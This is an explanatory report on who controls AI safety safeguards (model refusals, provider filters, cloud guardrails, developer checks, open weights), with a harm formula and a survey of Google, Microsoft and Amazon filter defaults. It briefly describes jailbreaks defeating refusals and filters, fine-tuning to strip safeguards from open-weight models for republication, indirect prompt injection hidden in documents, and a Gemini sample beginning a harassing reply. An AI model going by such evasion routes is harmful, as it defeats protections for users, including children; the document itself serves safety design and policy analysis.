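# Safety features set by platforms and safety features left to developers

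## Where a safeguard can sit and who can switch it off

Most AI products are the work of several companies. One trains a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Another may rent out the computers that run it. A third builds the product people use, such as a tutoring website or a teddy bear. Each of these companies can supply safeguards, which are measures that keep the product from doing harm. "Platform" here means whatever many applications share and their developers do not build: the model, the service that runs it, the site that distributes it, the operating system or the app store. A platform may switch a safeguard on for everybody, or it may offer the safeguard and leave the rest to the downstream developer, the person or company that builds a product on someone else's model.

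### A child's question to a talking bear

Suppose a five-year-old asks a talking bear how to light a match. Questions like this were behind OpenAI's suspension of a real toy maker in November 2025, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Software turns the child's speech into text. The toy maker's own program, the application, then assembles a prompt, which is the full text sent to the model. The child's words are a small part of the prompt. The rest is the toy maker's instructions, which give the bear's name and manner and the subjects to avoid. ToyTalk, the research system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), always puts an administrative instruction first, a safety instruction second and the toy's persona well after both.

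The toy maker controls this layer completely. It could keep the question from reaching the model by detecting the word "match" and playing a recorded line about asking a grown-up. Google suggests blocklists and scripted replies of this kind to developers who use its Gemini models. Written safety instructions are weaker than they look. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, point out that the developer's instructions, the user's words and any web page the application fetches all reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing enforces which takes priority. How well a safety instruction works therefore depends on the model's training.

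The prompt then travels to a cloud service, a company that runs models on its own computers and rents out access. The toy maker's account there can have a policy, such as requiring every request to pass a certain filter. The prompt next reaches the API (application programming interface), the address where a customer's program sends text and gets text back. Here the provider checks who is calling, limits the number of requests and can block a customer it has banned. Often one company trains the model, runs the API and owns the cloud. Sometimes a reseller stands in between, and Zhou and colleagues note that the toy maker then has no easy way to verify which model it is getting.

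A content filter may check the prompt before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate program, a classifier, that scores text for categories such as violence or sexual content and blocks whatever scores too high. Its makers traditionally train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A general-purpose filter would probably let the match question through, because adults ask it too and the wording doesn't show that the speaker is five.

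The model then produces an answer. Whether it explains how to strike a match or suggests fetching a parent depends partly on the prompt and partly on refusal training, in which the model's developer trained it to decline harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they rated well. The refusals come from the same parameters (the billions of numbers that determine the model's output) as the rest of its behaviour. Earlier still, the developer chose the training data and could have left out texts on a subject such as nerve agents so that the model never learned it, though nobody would do this for matches.

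The answer passes back through the same stages in reverse order. A filter can check it on the way out, which helps when an innocent-looking question has drawn a harmful reply. The toy maker can then make a final check. In *ELLA* (2026), the developers of a children's robot added their own classifier, and the model has to replace any answer the classifier flags with a new one.

Developers stack layers like this because each of them sometimes fails, and a harmful answer has to get past them all. Stacking works best when the layers fail for different reasons. In the bear's case, the provider's filter and the model's refusals could both fail for the same reason, because neither has any information about the child's age unless the toy maker supplies it. This seems to be the best argument for leaving some safeguards to the downstream developer. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*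 makes this argument explicitly, saying that the company applies refusal training and monitoring across its platform and that the developer, who controls the product and its audience, is best placed to deal with that product's particular risks.

Some layers are not involved when the bear answers a question. If the bear were an iPad app, it could use the language model built into Apple's operating systems, without sending the question off the device. Apple's filters check both the input and the output of that model, according to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), but Apple still holds developers responsible for the experience in their apps. An app store, which reviews apps before customers can install them, could reject the bear. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face, from which people download models, can remove a model or restrict who may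 download it.

### Locked, default-on, opt-in or absent

Each of these safeguards can be locked, default-on, opt-in or absent. A *locked* safeguard is one the developer cannot switch off, or can switch off only with the platform's approval. A *default-on* safeguard works unless the developer or customer switches it off, and an *opt-in* safeguard does nothing until one of them switches it on. A safeguard is *absent* when nobody along the route offers it. A filter that the toy maker never switched on protects a child no more than a filter that does not exist, but it can be fixed by changing a setting, whereas a missing filter has to be built.

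How deep a safeguard sits in the system does not determine who can switch it off. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared content filters at four large vendors and found different controls on filters that sit in roughly the same place. One vendor sells a layer that customers configure, another enforces its filter on its own servers, a third offers a free classifier that runs only when customers call it, and the fourth combines adjustable thresholds with a few fixed blocks.

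A single model's behaviour can be divided in the same way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains some rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override and a larger set of defaults that developers or users can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. A hard rule forbids helping with a bomb, while the policy against abuse is a default, so a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one.

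A toy maker that uses the API cannot delete the hard rule, because it only exchanges text with the model and cannot change the model's parameters. (A provider that also sells customised training of its models gives up some of this protection.) The label "locked" refers only to who can switch a safeguard off, and a locked safeguard can still fail. Users sometimes find wording that gets round a refusal (a jailbreak), and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

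A safeguard can also be optional for a company but compulsory for its programmers. Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, offers filters that take effect only if a customer creates them. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes how a customer's administrator can impose such a filter on every model request from every account in the organisation, in a version that individual teams cannot modify. Unless the administrator chooses otherwise, however, a team can still mark only part of its text for checking.

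MIT App Inventor, which beginners use to build phone apps, does something similar. Its chatbot feature sends every prompt through OpenAI's moderation filter, even when another company's model will answer, according to a reply from the project in the forum thread *Chatbot (Component , not extension) Extension*. OpenAI leaves it to developers to call that filter, but pupils who build an app with this feature get the filter even if they have never heard of it.

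Contracts make the categories a little less distinct. Anthropic requires additional safeguards when a product lets minors interact directly with its models, and its guidance covers measures such as age verification and content filtering. The company monitors use of its API and can act against violators. The toy maker's filter is still an opt-in safeguard in the terms above, because it does not exist until the toy maker builds or buys it.

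### When someone downloads the weights

The models discussed so far run on their provider's computers. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes its parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download, run and alter. ToyTalk's researchers run a small open-weight model from Meta's Llama family on their own server, so a child's question never passes through any API or filter that Meta operates.

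*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. It also cannot recall the copies or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version.

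| Layer | Who controls it when a provider serves the model | What becomes of it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's developer | Gaps in what the model learned remain |
| Refusal training | The model's developer | Remains until someone trains or edits it away |
| API filter | The provider, the customer or both | No longer applies |
| Cloud policy | The cloud company and the customer's administrator | Applies only if the copy runs on that cloud |
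| Model-hosting site | Plays no part | The site can restrict or remove its own listing, with no reach over copies elsewhere |
| Operating system or app store | The platform's owner | Store rules still cover an app that uses the copy, though not a website |
| Application | The downstream developer | Stays with the downstream developer, and may hold the only filter left |

When a developer releases a model's weights, only the safeguards built into the weights go with them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. By their own account this is slightly too strong, because they also recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data so that downstream users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. Filtering also has limits, since a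 user can put the missing material into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool that finds it.

Refusals are more exposed because *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, alters the parameters that produce them. Fine-tuning has ordinary, useful purposes. A toy maker might fine-tune a model on a few thousand gentle bedtime conversations, and may weaken its refusals without meaning to. Someone who wants the refusals gone can choose examples that remove them. Deliberate removal needs to happen only once. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which people without that skill can download the result. The largest models need expensive hardware, so some of those people can't run them.

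A product built on open weights can still have filters. The classifier in ELLA is a downloadable model, and a cloud company that hosts open-weight models can put its usual filter in front of them. But open weights change who chooses the safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns model-level safeguards to the provider when an API serves the model, and to whoever deploys the model when its weights are open.

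### Activity, effect and displacement

Arguments about defaults often conflate three quantities that need to be measured separately. A default most directly affects how often a safeguard is active. If a provider changes its filter from opt-in to default-on, for example, the number of talking toys that use it might rise from 40 in 100 to 95. This large increase in use might not change harm at all. If the filter lets the child's question about matches through, as one built for adult conversation might well do, then 55 more toys in every 100 have a filter that does nothing for this child.

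The harm that a safeguard prevents where it is active needs to be measured separately, against what the other layers would have stopped anyway. If a filter blocks a thousand requests and the model would have refused 990 of them, the filter has stopped only ten that would otherwise have got through.

Some users may respond to a safeguard by moving to a tool without it, which is called displacement. For the bear, displacement is probably close to zero, since few five-year-olds will look for a similar toy with fewer safeguards. An adult who wants fake nude pictures of a colleague has a stronger motive and more alternatives. Ansari cites an argument that restricting access to open-weight models, without also controlling hardware, simply displaces the risk. "Simply" implies that nearly everyone moves, but some people will give up, and how many do so presumably varies a great deal with the kind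 of harm.

Some of these quantities are easier to observe than others. Researchers can often count active settings by scanning software from outside, but they cannot count harm that never happened. People who have left for another tool no longer appear in the first provider's logs.

### The careless and the determined developer

A default can matter a great deal for one toy maker and hardly at all for another. A careless developer never thinks about the setting, so the child gets whatever the platform chose. The company might have four employees and a shipping deadline, and have copied its code from the provider's sample. It does not object to a filter and may not know there is one.

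"Careless" is a bit unfair to some of these companies, which try to make their products safe but do it badly. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. It offers ready-made policies, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay, that developers can feed to a classifier. Because the policies are opt-in, they help developers who look for them but not a company focused on its shipping date.

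The determined developer wants the safeguard off, perhaps for a good reason, as with a medical service whose questions about overdoses keep triggering the filter, or perhaps because the product is meant to do harm. This developer can switch off a default-on filter in a few minutes. If the filter is locked, the developer can put up with it, ask the platform for an exception, move to a laxer provider, or run a model from downloaded weights, where no provider can lock a filter in place. A lock therefore achieves more when the platform is harder to leave. A developer who needs a model that only one company sells, or customers whom only one app store reaches, may well stay and accept the lock.

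The person trying to get around a safeguard is often someone other than the platform or the developer. Ansari treats the company that deploys a model, the user who types into it and the person who fine-tunes it as separate possible adversaries, because each has different means. An older brother who borrows the toy bear to see what he can make it say has no access to its settings. He gets whatever protection the toy maker left in place, which is the platform's default if the toy maker was careless.

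## When a default should change the amount of harm

The careless toy maker keeps whatever setting the platform chose. People tend to do the same with pensions, insurance and organ donation, and psychologists have measured how strong this tendency is. Their research isn't about AI filters, but it gives some idea of how much changing a default changes behaviour, and when it does so without changing the outcome.

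### Why people keep the default

In some countries people are organ donors only if they register (opt-in), while in others every adult is presumed to be a donor unless they object (opt-out). Johnson and Goldstein compared 11 European countries in 2003. According to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024), consent rates in that comparison averaged about 15% in the four opt-in countries and 98% in the seven opt-out ones.

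Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, who could change their status with one click. When the default was to be a donor, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to be one. With no default, 79% agreed, which suggests that most of these people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing.

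Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep defaults: doing so takes no effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and they treat it as normal, so leaving it feels like giving something up. All three could apply to the toy maker. Changing a filter means reading the documentation, the company may assume the provider knows best, and if its app has always run without a filter, it may not think of one as missing.

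The average effect is smaller than the gap between the European countries. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied a great deal, with a clearly positive effect in 46 datasets, an effect indistinguishable from zero in ten and a negative effect in two. Sampling error explains only about 2% of this variation, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular default.

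To find out why defaults worked better in some studies than in others, two trained raters scored each study for the three mechanisms. Defaults had more effect where people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Surprisingly, the effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it. Real institutions do vary it. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. An AI provider can likewise let developers turn off its filter on a settings page or require them to fill in an application form.

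Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, though they lacked the data to test this. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Both ideas suggest that a default will influence careless developers much more than determined ones.

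### A formula for the harm avoided

Suppose a provider changes a filter from opt-in to default-on. Sort the developers into groups that behave alike. The harm avoided is the sum, over all the groups, of

**E × (a_on − a_off) × e × (1 − s)**

- *E* is the harm that the group's products would cause without the filter.
- *a* is the share of that harm arising in products where the filter is active. It is a_off while the filter is opt-in and a_on once it is default-on.
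- *e* is the fraction of the harm that the filter stops where it is active, over and above what other layers would have stopped.
- *s* is the fraction of the stopped harm that happens anyway through displacement.

The terms multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero the default hardly matters for that group.

In an example with invented numbers, total harm without the filter is 100 units, and the filter stops half the harm wherever it is active (e = 0.5). Among careless developers, the filter covers 2% of the harm under opt-in and 80% under default-on, and nobody moves to other tools (s = 0). Among determined developers, it covers none of the harm under opt-in and 10% under default-on, and nine-tenths of the harm it stops reappears on other tools (s = 0.9). A locked setting raises the covered share (a_on) to 1 for both groups.

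| Who causes the 100 units of harm | Avoided by default-on | Avoided by a locked setting |
|---|---|---|
| Careless 80, determined 20 | 31.3 | 40.2 |
| Careless 20, determined 80 | 8.2 | 13.8 |

The same filter with the same default avoids almost four times as much harm in the upper row as in the lower one. In the upper row, careless developers account for 31.2 (80 × 0.78 × 0.5) of the 31.3 units avoided. Determined developers account for the other 0.1, because most of them switch the filter off, and most of the harm it blocks for those who leave it on moves elsewhere.

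In the upper row, the lock avoids 8.9 more units of harm than default-on does. Careless developers account for 8 of those units. A fifth of their harm had come from products with the filter off, perhaps because a programmer disabled it during testing and forgot to restore it. Determined developers, the usual reason for wanting a lock, account for only 0.9 units.

In the lower row, the value of a lock depends mainly on displacement (s). If half of the harm stopped among determined developers reappeared elsewhere, instead of nine-tenths, the lock would avoid 29.8 units of harm rather than 13.8. Arguments about locks therefore need an estimate of s.

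Two of the assumptions about careless developers are generous. One is that coverage jumps by 78 percentage points. If it rose by 27 points, the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, default-on would avoid only about 11 units in the upper row. Defaults probably affect people with no opinion about a setting more than the average person, and Microsoft's adoption figures for login security give some evidence of how much more.

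The other assumption is that neither developers nor users move elsewhere. This is reasonable for the talking bear but less so for a carelessly built image generator, because a determined user making fake nudes can leave even if the developer stays.

### More registered donors, perhaps no more donations

Organ donation also shows that a default can transform the setting without changing the outcome. Dallacker and colleagues tracked the number of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which all switched from opt-in to opt-out. Donation rates were already rising by about 2.7% a year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the new default look responsible for growth that was already happening. After allowing for this trend, the researchers found no visible benefit from the switch. Their best estimate was a fall of under 2%, with a margin of error that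 included zero.

This can happen because relatives can often still refuse, and a hospital needs trained staff to recover the organs. In the formula, the default greatly increased a, but e stayed close to zero. e is also close to zero for the filter that lets through the child's question about matches.

Other researchers are more favourable to opt-out. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in transplant services alongside it. Dallacker and colleagues reply that earlier before-and-after studies did not control for the upward trend. Their own analysis covers only five countries, so it can't rule out a benefit in a country with better hospitals or more willing families.

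### The case for the platform

One legal test places liability for an accident on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) helped make this idea standard. A provider looks like a good candidate because it can build a filter once and put it in front of every application, whereas a thousand developers would each have to build their own, and many wouldn't.

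A commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that changing a design to guard against user error is often efficient, because one central change saves every user from having to be constantly careful. Guarding against malice is often inefficient, the commenter argues, because an intelligent adversary can react to the design and the designer can't react back. In the upper row of the example, user error corresponds roughly to the 31.2 units and malice to the 0.1. The commenter is a bit too pessimistic about models that run on the provider's own computers, since the provider can update its filter or close an account. The objection applies fully to downloaded weights.

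A provider can also see more than any one customer. If somebody tries the same jailbreak on forty apps, each developer sees one strange message, while the provider sees all forty. The provider can also act quickly. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that cloud companies already measure their customers' use for billing and can withdraw access in real time. Billing records show how much a customer computes but not what it asks, so spotting the repeated jailbreak also requires monitoring content. In the formula, this visibility raises e, even for developers who left the filter on without thinking about it.

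The least-cost test often does not identify a single party. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The model's developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, the platform that distributed the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. The working paper leans towards placing responsibility on developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, and suggests focusing on the end user for deliberate misuse.

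Even a provider that can prevent harm cheaply may have little reason to. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider's safety training improves the model for every firm, so the total value of that training grows with the number of firms. The provider gains from it only by charging higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the value with the firms, so the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

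When the provider makes its product safer, the firms in this model spend less on safety themselves. Total protection never falls as a result, but it may not rise either. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of protection. If the provider's contribution goes from 30 units to 60, each firm cuts its own from 70 to 40, and customers are no safer. Protection improves only once the provider contributes more than 100 units.

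This is a weaker objection to platform safeguards than it might seem, because all the firms in Tsoy's model weigh the cost of accidents carefully. A careless developer that was contributing nothing to safety has nothing to cut, so its customers get the full benefit of the extra 30 units. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### The case for the developer

In computer science, the *end-to-end argument* holds that some functions can be completed only with the knowledge of the application, so a shared layer, such as a network, should not try to supply them in full. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet of data, but the file may also be damaged on the disk or in a computer's memory, where the network's check doesn't reach. The program therefore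 has to read the finished copy and compare its checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) with that of the original. Once it does this, a more reliable network saves some repeat transfers but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

Child safety in the talking bear is such a function, because only the toy maker knows that the speaker is five. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argued in 2024 that a securities firm using a generic AI model is far better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law, since the firm can have a compliance team. *Mapping AI Policy* also says that measures close to the user can be more precise. It adds that harms recognisable without context are rare, and that child sexual abuse material is one of the few clear cases.

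A shared layer also imposes its drawbacks on applications that don't need it. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a live phone call, where resending every damaged packet causes delays that are worse than a moment of noise. Resending does help with a recorded message. Similarly, a filter strict enough for a toy may be useless to a hospital.

These are good reasons to expect a higher e from a developer's own safeguard. But the end-to-end argument depends on the application carrying out its check, and careless developers mostly skip it. In the worked example, an opt-in safeguard covers only 2% of the harm from these developers, so even a perfect one can't stop more than that. A mediocre default-on filter stops 40% (0.80 × 0.5).

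The argument also assumes that the application's developer wants the function. Someone who writes a file-transfer program wants files to arrive intact, but a determined developer doesn't want the filter. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, therefore makes trust a criterion for deciding where a function should go. Saltzer and colleagues, who called their argument a guideline and not an absolute rule, had already allowed for misbehaving programs. They saw no need for the network to encrypt traffic for applications that encrypt their own, but thought it might encrypt everything anyway to stop such programs from leaking data.

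A provider can get some of the benefit of both positions by making the developer choose. For example, it could refuse to activate an account until the developer says whether children will use the product, and then set the filter to match. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention compulsory choices like this as an alternative to defaults. Unless the developer lied, the provider would learn the one fact it lacks, and the toy maker would no longer need to know that a filter exists.

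Making developers responsible for safety may also change how the provider behaves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a developer who each add safety to a product and share the revenue. In this model, a weak legal minimum that applies only to the developer can make the product less safe.

The simplest version of the model shows why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and that each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and the provider makes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the law requires the developer to bring the product up to 1.8, the provider can add nothing and collect 1.8. The developer still makes a small profit of 0.18 by doing all the work,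 so safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Also requiring the provider to add at least 1 unit brings safety back to 2. In the paper's own analysis, suitable rules for both companies can do better than no rule.

Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect in a model with competition between firms and different cost assumptions, so the effect is possible but not general. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) conclude in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that holding the company that operates an AI system liable for its errors can be desirable only if this leads the company to monitor the system. All three models concern laws and investment, and none tests a default setting, but they suggest that leaving safety to the developer works badly when the developer does nothing in response.

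Another objection to platform safeguards is that a shared filter is a single point of failure. If a thousand applications depend on one filter, an error in it, or a jailbreak that defeats it, affects all of them at once. *Mapping AI Policy* observes that a failure by one of many competitors is likely to do less damage than a failure by a dominant company, and that others may notice the problem sooner. The formula doesn't include this effect because it uses averages. A thousand separate filters that each fail 1% of the time have the same average e as one shared filter that fails 1% of the time. For insults or bad advice, the average is probably good enough. For harms that society can't absorb all at once, relying on one filter is a real disadvantage, and a second filter of a different design is more valuable than its effect on the average suggests.

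### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only harm avoided, so it always ranks the stricter setting higher. A lock that avoids 40.2 units ranks above a default that avoids 31.3, even if the lock makes a medical service unusable. Overblocking is a problem in itself, and researchers have measured it separately. It also affects the formula's result, because a developer whose customers complain about refusals is more likely to switch the filter off, which lowers a_on. A provider that makes its default filter stricter could therefore prevent less harm.

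False reassurance can make matters even worse. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers linking its parts. Programmers knew about the check and assumed their files were safe, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

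A platform filter could mislead a conscientious developer in the same way. Say a company's products would cause 25 units of harm with no protection, and its own check stops 60%, leaving 10. If the provider then introduces a default-on filter that stops 50%, and the company drops its own check because the platform now "handles safety", the harm rises to 12.5 units. The formula cannot show this increase because none of its terms can turn negative when a filter becomes more widely used.

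There is some evidence of this reaction among organ donors. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donation rose by a statistically insignificant 7%, while living donation, such as giving a kidney, fell by 29%. Surveys and experiments linked the fall to a belief that the new default had solved the shortage. Three of the six countries switched during the pandemic, when transplant services were disrupted, so the exact size of the fall is somewhat uncertain. The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism, but developers who drop a safety check are in a quite different situation from people deciding whether to donate a kidney.

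Finally, the formula treats e and s as fixed, although attackers adapt. A new filter may stop half of all harmful requests in its first month and far fewer after a working jailbreak has spread. A popular shared filter also gives attackers more reason to look for a jailbreak. Displacement can grow for a related reason. *Mapping AI Policy* says that the better controls on cloud computing work in the short term, the stronger the incentive to route around them. A measurement taken just after a default changes will therefore tend to overstate the lasting benefit when the people causing the harm are determined. This matters much less when they are careless, since a company that never noticed the filter is not looking for a way past it.

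## What AI platforms switch on, leave off or lock

A developer who ignores the safety settings gets the platform's defaults, which differ widely among the large platforms. Platforms often revise the documentation that lists their settings, so this section gives dates where the documents can be dated. Google is the most useful case because it reversed its own default.

### Google's change from medium to off

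Google's early default was strict. Its *Safety settings* for PaLM, the family of models it sold before Gemini, covered six adjustable filters. By default, the filters for sexual, violent, dangerous and medical content blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, and those for derogatory and toxic text also blocked low-probability content. By July 2024, when developers were using Gemini 1.5, Google had reduced the filters to four (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), all of which blocked medium- and high-probability content by default.

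The October 2026 version of Google's *Safety settings* page lists "Off" as the default filter setting for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Google says the model's "inherent safety" makes additional filters unnecessary by default. Developers can still switch on any of these filters, along with a newer one for jailbreaks. Blocks on content that endangers children remain locked, as they were for PaLM.

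In 2024, Google told developers that the default medium filter suited most uses and that they should adjust it only if their application consistently needed something else. It now recommends the new default, no filter, in almost the same terms.

With the filter off, stopping harmful text is left to the model, which can write text that the filter would have blocked. Google's *Safety and content filters* (July 2026 version) includes a sample program for Google's business cloud service, which also offers Gemini. The program's prompt contains an instruction to be as mean as possible and a request for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The model begins to answer, but the harassment filter scores the reply as medium for both probability and severity and blocks it. With the filter off, the user would have received the reply. The sample uses the strictest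 threshold, but the old medium default would also have blocked the reply.

This example shows that refusal training doesn't stop everything the filter would. Rude remarks about the universe are harmless, but other content that gets through might matter more.

"Inherent safety" implies that *e* in the formula, the filter's added effect, is close to zero. If Gemini 2.5 already refuses nearly everything harmful that the filter would have caught, switching the filter off lets through few additional harmful answers. Google could check this by running the old filter on the new model's answers without blocking any, and counting the harmful ones it flags. The settings page doesn't include this figure. The claim is plausible for plain requests, which newer models are generally better at refusing. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, because wording that gets a model to answer doesn't necessarily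 change how a separate classifier scores the answer.

The loss of the old filter is also a little less serious because, on the Gemini API, it scores only how *probable* it is that content is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would think the second more violent. If the filter gave a mild insult a high probability of being harassment, and gave dangerous instructions written in unfamiliar jargon a low probability of being unsafe, a medium threshold would block the insult and let the instructions through.

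The cloud service handles this better, at least for customers who switch the filter on. Its standard method scores each answer for probability and severity, and blocks the answer if either score reaches the threshold. If a customer sets the filter in the cloud console, the service's control website, it uses only the probability score. The same filter setting can therefore block different answers depending on where the customer set it.

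### What an unchanged program inherits

Suppose the toy maker wrote its program in 2024 for Gemini 1.5 and didn't specify any safety settings. Every request went through four filters at the medium threshold. If the company later switches to a current model by changing only the model's name in its code, those filters will be off.

The effect on other developers depends on which thresholds their code sets. A program that sets all four explicitly should keep them. A program that sets only one, perhaps because the developer worried about sexual content and was satisfied with the rest, keeps that one and loses the other three, because Google applies the current default to every category the code doesn't mention. That developer read the documentation and made a sensible decision, but relied on a default that later changed.

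The new default removes the filter mainly for people who had never changed the setting. It hardly affects developers determined to avoid filtering, who in July 2024 could already set the API to block nothing on each request.

A developer who turns the filter off on Google's cloud service also stops receiving safety scores, which a company might have been logging to spot abusive users. A separate setting blocks nothing and still returns the scores, but Google restricts who can use it, so some customers can turn off the filter only by giving up the scores.

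Google ties each version of the cloud filter to a version of the model and does not update the filter after release. A customer who switches the filter back on therefore gets one that behaves predictably, which matters to a company that has tested its product carefully. However, a jailbreak that defeats the filter will probably keep working until the customer moves to a newer model.

### Microsoft's filter stays on

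Microsoft's cloud service checks prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, according to a December 2025 version of Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. The filter grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and by default it blocks medium and high. Any customer can make it stricter or loosen it to block only high-severity content.

A customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed" customers could apply, and in December 2025 Microsoft wasn't accepting new applications. For a start-up, the filter therefore blocked content of medium severity and above by default, and blocking of high-severity content couldn't be turned off. In a June 2026 description of its defaults, Microsoft calls all its safety policies configurable and doesn't mention approval alongside that claim. The rule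 may have changed, or the wording may be imprecise.

The default medium threshold lets low-severity content through. Microsoft classifies "I hate you! You are so stupid." as low severity, so a talking toy bear could say this to a child without triggering the filter. Low-severity self-harm content includes both instructions for drastic, unhealthy weight loss and a grieving person's request for advice about thoughts of self-harm. The strictest setting would block both, leaving the grieving person without an answer. No threshold can separate the two, but the developer of a diet app would know to worry about the weight-loss instructions, and the developer of a counselling app would know to worry about the grieving person's request.

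Filters for jailbreaks, copyrighted text and code copied from public sources are also on by default, and any customer can switch them off. In some cases, however, customers must leave a filter on to stay covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend them in certain copyright disputes.

Several other filters are off until the customer switches them on. One looks for indirect attacks, in which instructions are hidden in a document that the model will later read. It seems to be off by default because it requires the developer to format the prompt so that documents are separate from the rest. As in the end-to-end argument, Microsoft can't do this centrally, because it doesn't know which part of the text came from a stranger's web page.

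The filter's coverage is also uneven. In May 2026, Microsoft applied it to OpenAI's and other companies' models, but for two of Meta's Llama models that accept pictures, the filter checked only the text. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for the four main categories in eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others. The filter may therefore not work very well in a toy that speaks Polish, even though it is switched on.

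Microsoft's service resells OpenAI's models, so a developer who finds Microsoft's filter too strict can buy them directly from OpenAI, which applies a different set of checks. Switching takes a new account and some changes to the code, without any hacking or downloaded weights. The value of Microsoft's lock therefore depends partly on OpenAI's defaults.

### Amazon lets the customer build the filter

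A Bedrock customer builds its own filter, which Amazon calls a "guardrail", by choosing which harms, topics and words it covers. The option to impose a guardrail across a whole organisation moved from preview to general availability on 3 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

On AWS's Bedrock, a single request can have three guardrails, one each from the organisation, the account and the application. AWS enforces them all, and where they conflict, the strictest control applies. On Microsoft's service, by contrast, a programmer can name a different filter in an individual request, and it overrides the one attached to the deployment. A security team can therefore guarantee a minimum level of protection more easily on Bedrock. On Microsoft's service, the team would also have to control which filters its programmers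 can create.

The administrator still has to make sure the guardrail exists in every region where the company wants it enforced, because requests sent through a forgotten region would go unchecked. Amazon also charges for each enforced guardrail according to how much text it checks. A small company may therefore leave this opt-in safeguard off to save money, even if it hasn't overlooked it.

Amazon advertises that guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. This figure is an upper limit, and it isn't an estimate of *e* because the model would have refused some of those prompts anyway. It also doesn't measure how many Bedrock customers have a guardrail, and the filter blocks nothing for customers without one.

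### What OpenAI applies to everyone and what it only offers

OpenAI, by contrast, checks its customers' requests for a few severe dangers and leaves most filtering of ordinary harmful content to the model's refusals and the developer.

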